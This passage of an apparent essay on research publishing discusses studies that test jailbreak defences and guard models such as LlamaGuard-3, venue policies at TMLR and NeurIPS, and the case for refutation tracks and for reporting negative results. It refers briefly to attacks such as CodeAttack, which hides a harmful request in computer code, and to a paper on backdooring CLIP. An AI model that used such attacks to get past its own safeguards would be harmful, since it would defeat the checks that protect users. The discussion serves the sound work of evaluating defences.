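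Even with these checks, the conclusions depend on the choice of attacks. Without CodeAttack, which hides a request in computer code, nine of the ten changes from translation would pass the threshold, but only two of the changes from the extra check would. Zhang and colleagues report this dependence themselves, and it limits how far anyone can generalise from their list of eleven.

Their main claim about the trade-off also depends on the limits they chose. None of their 30 configurations kept the share of broken requests at or below 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of harmless ones. If they had set the first limit at 50%, LlamaGuard-3 with the extra check would have met both. The team reasonably considers 49% unsafe, but an operator already using LlamaGuard-3 might well accept 6.5 points more refusals to reduce the share of broken requests from 66% to 49%. They could have written a method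 paper, but readers would have learned less from it about why refusals rise so much more with the other guards.

A characterisation study can require a lot of computation. Running eleven attacks on 100 requests in 30 configurations takes 33,000 attack runs, before any repeats. *Breaking the Assumptions* needed 13,800 records, which its team produced on one workstation. A small laboratory can apply the approach of either study to one defence and two models.

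### What venues accept in 2026

The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) has the rules that best suit a small study. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers judge whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested. If the claims go beyond the evidence, the authors may run more experiments or reduce the claims. Reviewers may not reject a paper because its method isn't novel or doesn't beat the best previous score. If they are unsure whether anyone would be interested, they should generally assume that someone would.

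TMLR still turns some work away, and gives the example of a class report that reruns a published paper's experiments without producing any general insight. It contrasts this with a report that systematically studies how far a method's results hold and draws practical lessons. A note that reports only "24 to 16, unconfirmed" is closer to the class report, while the study of separate and spread-out jailbreaks would be closer to the systematic one.

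Authors now choose a contribution type when they submit to the NeurIPS main track, and one of the five is Negative Results. The reviewer guidelines require a paper of this type to analyse its result in depth, contradict a popular belief and change how researchers approach an important question. Reporting that an experiment "did not turn out as expected or hoped" is not enough, but the paper doesn't have to offer a solution. One example that NeurIPS (2026) gives is a 2016 study which showed that the accepted explanations of why models generalise could not account for neural networks.

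Most characterisation studies of defences would do better under the General type, where reviewers are told to value new insights from evaluating existing methods as highly as new methods. Authors should choose carefully, because nobody can change a paper's type after submission.

The Evaluations and Datasets track is another possibility. In its announcement, NeurIPS (2026) says that a submission need not "beat a baseline", and the NeurIPS call for papers lists audits, stress tests and negative results. The track treats evaluation itself as the object of study, so whether a paper fits depends on its emphasis. Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker who can choose among eleven attacks succeeds about four times as often as the average for single attacks suggests. That finding would fit well because it concerns how people test defences. An explanation of why one filter fails would probably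 fit the main track better.

Replications can go to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which began in 2018 and is an official NeurIPS track for the first time this year. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) describes a careful, well-documented failure to reproduce a result as "a genuine contribution to the literature", and NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* welcomes confirmations equally. TMLR must accept a paper first, and the MLRC committee then checks only whether it suits the track. The paper under test must have appeared in a leading machine learning venue in 2025 or later, so a new attack on the 2024 defence Sabre would not qualify. Accepted papers don't enter the NeurIPS proceedings.

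NeurIPS scheduled the track's first notifications for 7 October 2026, so it is too early to tell how the track treats studies of defences. TMLR's reproducibility certificates, which make a paper a candidate for the track, give a rough idea of what might be accepted. In June, TMLR (2026) gave one to a paper on planting a backdoor in CLIP, a model that links images and text. In May, TMLR (2026) gave another to *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, which, judging by its title, is a characterisation study, though of planning rather than security.

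The NeurIPS Journal Track, which is easy to confuse with MLRC, presents journal papers of every kind. NeurIPS (2026) lists 64 TMLR papers in the track, including VLMGuard, which trains detectors of malicious prompts, and RPP, which detects tampered training data. Judging by their titles, both propose defences, so their selection is not evidence that NeurIPS rewards people who re-test defences.

### The case for a refutations track

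*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that conferences should go further and create a track for "Refutations and Critiques". Peer review inevitably lets some flawed papers through, they argue, and conferences, unlike journals, have no editors who can attach a correction or force a retraction. Reviewers have only a few weeks and few incentives, so stricter reviewing is unlikely to solve the problem. Critics have to use blogs and social media, where no independent expert checks either side.

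Two of their examples show how little attention corrections get. A critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the original. In another case, a researcher found that a new training algorithm had been compared with a badly tuned rival. He said the research community wouldn't value a paper about it, and he never documented the finding outside Twitter.

Schaeffer and colleagues would accept critiques of work that reports correct numbers but misinterprets them. This would cover many defence papers, such as the one that correctly reported 57% robust accuracy against a weak attack. The criticised paper's authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to that paper.

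Schaeffer and colleagues also discuss objections to the track. One is that main tracks already accept important refutations, some of which have won awards. They answer that reviewers are often indifferent to criticism of work they don't care about, and that some have ties to the criticised authors. Another is that the track would attract petty or hostile papers, so they would require every submission to address a central claim and to discuss the research rather than the researchers. Refutations can also be wrong, as the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" was, which is one reason to involve the original authors.

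Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for their proposal is mostly anecdotal, and several of them have written refutations that such a track would reward. Their replies also don't solve the problem that a venue publishing only refutations gives researchers a reason to look for failures and stop once they find one. If ten teams re-test a sound defence and one gets a bad result by chance, only that team has a paper to submit. MLRC avoids this by accepting confirmations, but it covers only work whose main subject is reproducibility, so it meets just part of the demand.

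### Surprise, unpublished results and overworked reviewers

Suppose 100 laboratories each test a different defence on 100 paired prompts. Ten of the defences lower the success rate by 8 points and the other 90 do nothing. If each test has 47% power to detect an 8-point reduction, about five of the useful defences will show a significant gain, and so will about two of the useless ones. If only significant gains get published, readers see about seven papers, two of them about useless defences, and never learn of the other 93 tests. Laboratories will then waste time retesting some of the same ideas.

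A venue that accepts negative results only if they are surprising does little to correct this, because most of the 93 results would surprise nobody. For example, the perplexity filter's developers had already said that it fails on prompts written by people, so the finding that it detected none in 3,000 records would be unlikely to meet the NeurIPS standard for originality. The finding is still useful to anyone thinking of installing the filter.

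Surprising negative results are also more likely to be wrong. Imagine that researchers are 90% sure that a defence works, and a study with 80% power finds no significant gain. This happens 20% of the time if the defence works and 97.5% of the time if it does nothing. The probability that the defence does nothing is then

$$\frac{0.1\times0.975}{0.1\times0.975+0.9\times0.2}\approx 35\% ,$$

so the negative result is probably a miss. If the researchers had been only 50% sure beforehand, the same result would make it 83% likely that the defence does nothing. NeurIPS is therefore right to demand a deeper analysis along with the surprise. But a venue that selects for surprise will tend to receive the less reliable negative results and miss the more reliable ones.

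The opposite worry is that a low bar would give reviewers too many papers. In the example, a venue that took every test would have to review 14 times as many papers as one that took only the significant gains. In *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm*, a forum user named root reports that the main track received 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 5,290. Anyone can now run 100 prompts in an afternoon and have a language model write up the result. Some people may already be doing something similar. NeurIPS planned to ask for evidence of substantial human work on 123 submissions to its 2026 position paper track, or 12.7% of the total, according to a copy of a post by the track's chairs.

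Reviewers' time is much scarcer than conference space. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that space played a negligible role in decisions and that the main track accepted fewer papers than the venue could hold. So the bar for acceptance should depend on how much reviewing a result needs, and surprise is a poor guide to that.

A negative result deserves full review if its interval rules out any effect large enough to matter, or if the paper explains the failure and tests the explanation. With a margin of 5 points, none of the 93 unpublished tests would meet the first condition, because 100 prompts like those in the running example give too wide an interval. The researchers who ran these tests could instead put the minimum report and each request's outcome in a public archive, without peer review. Whoever later pools the results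 would check them, and only for the defences that people still care about.
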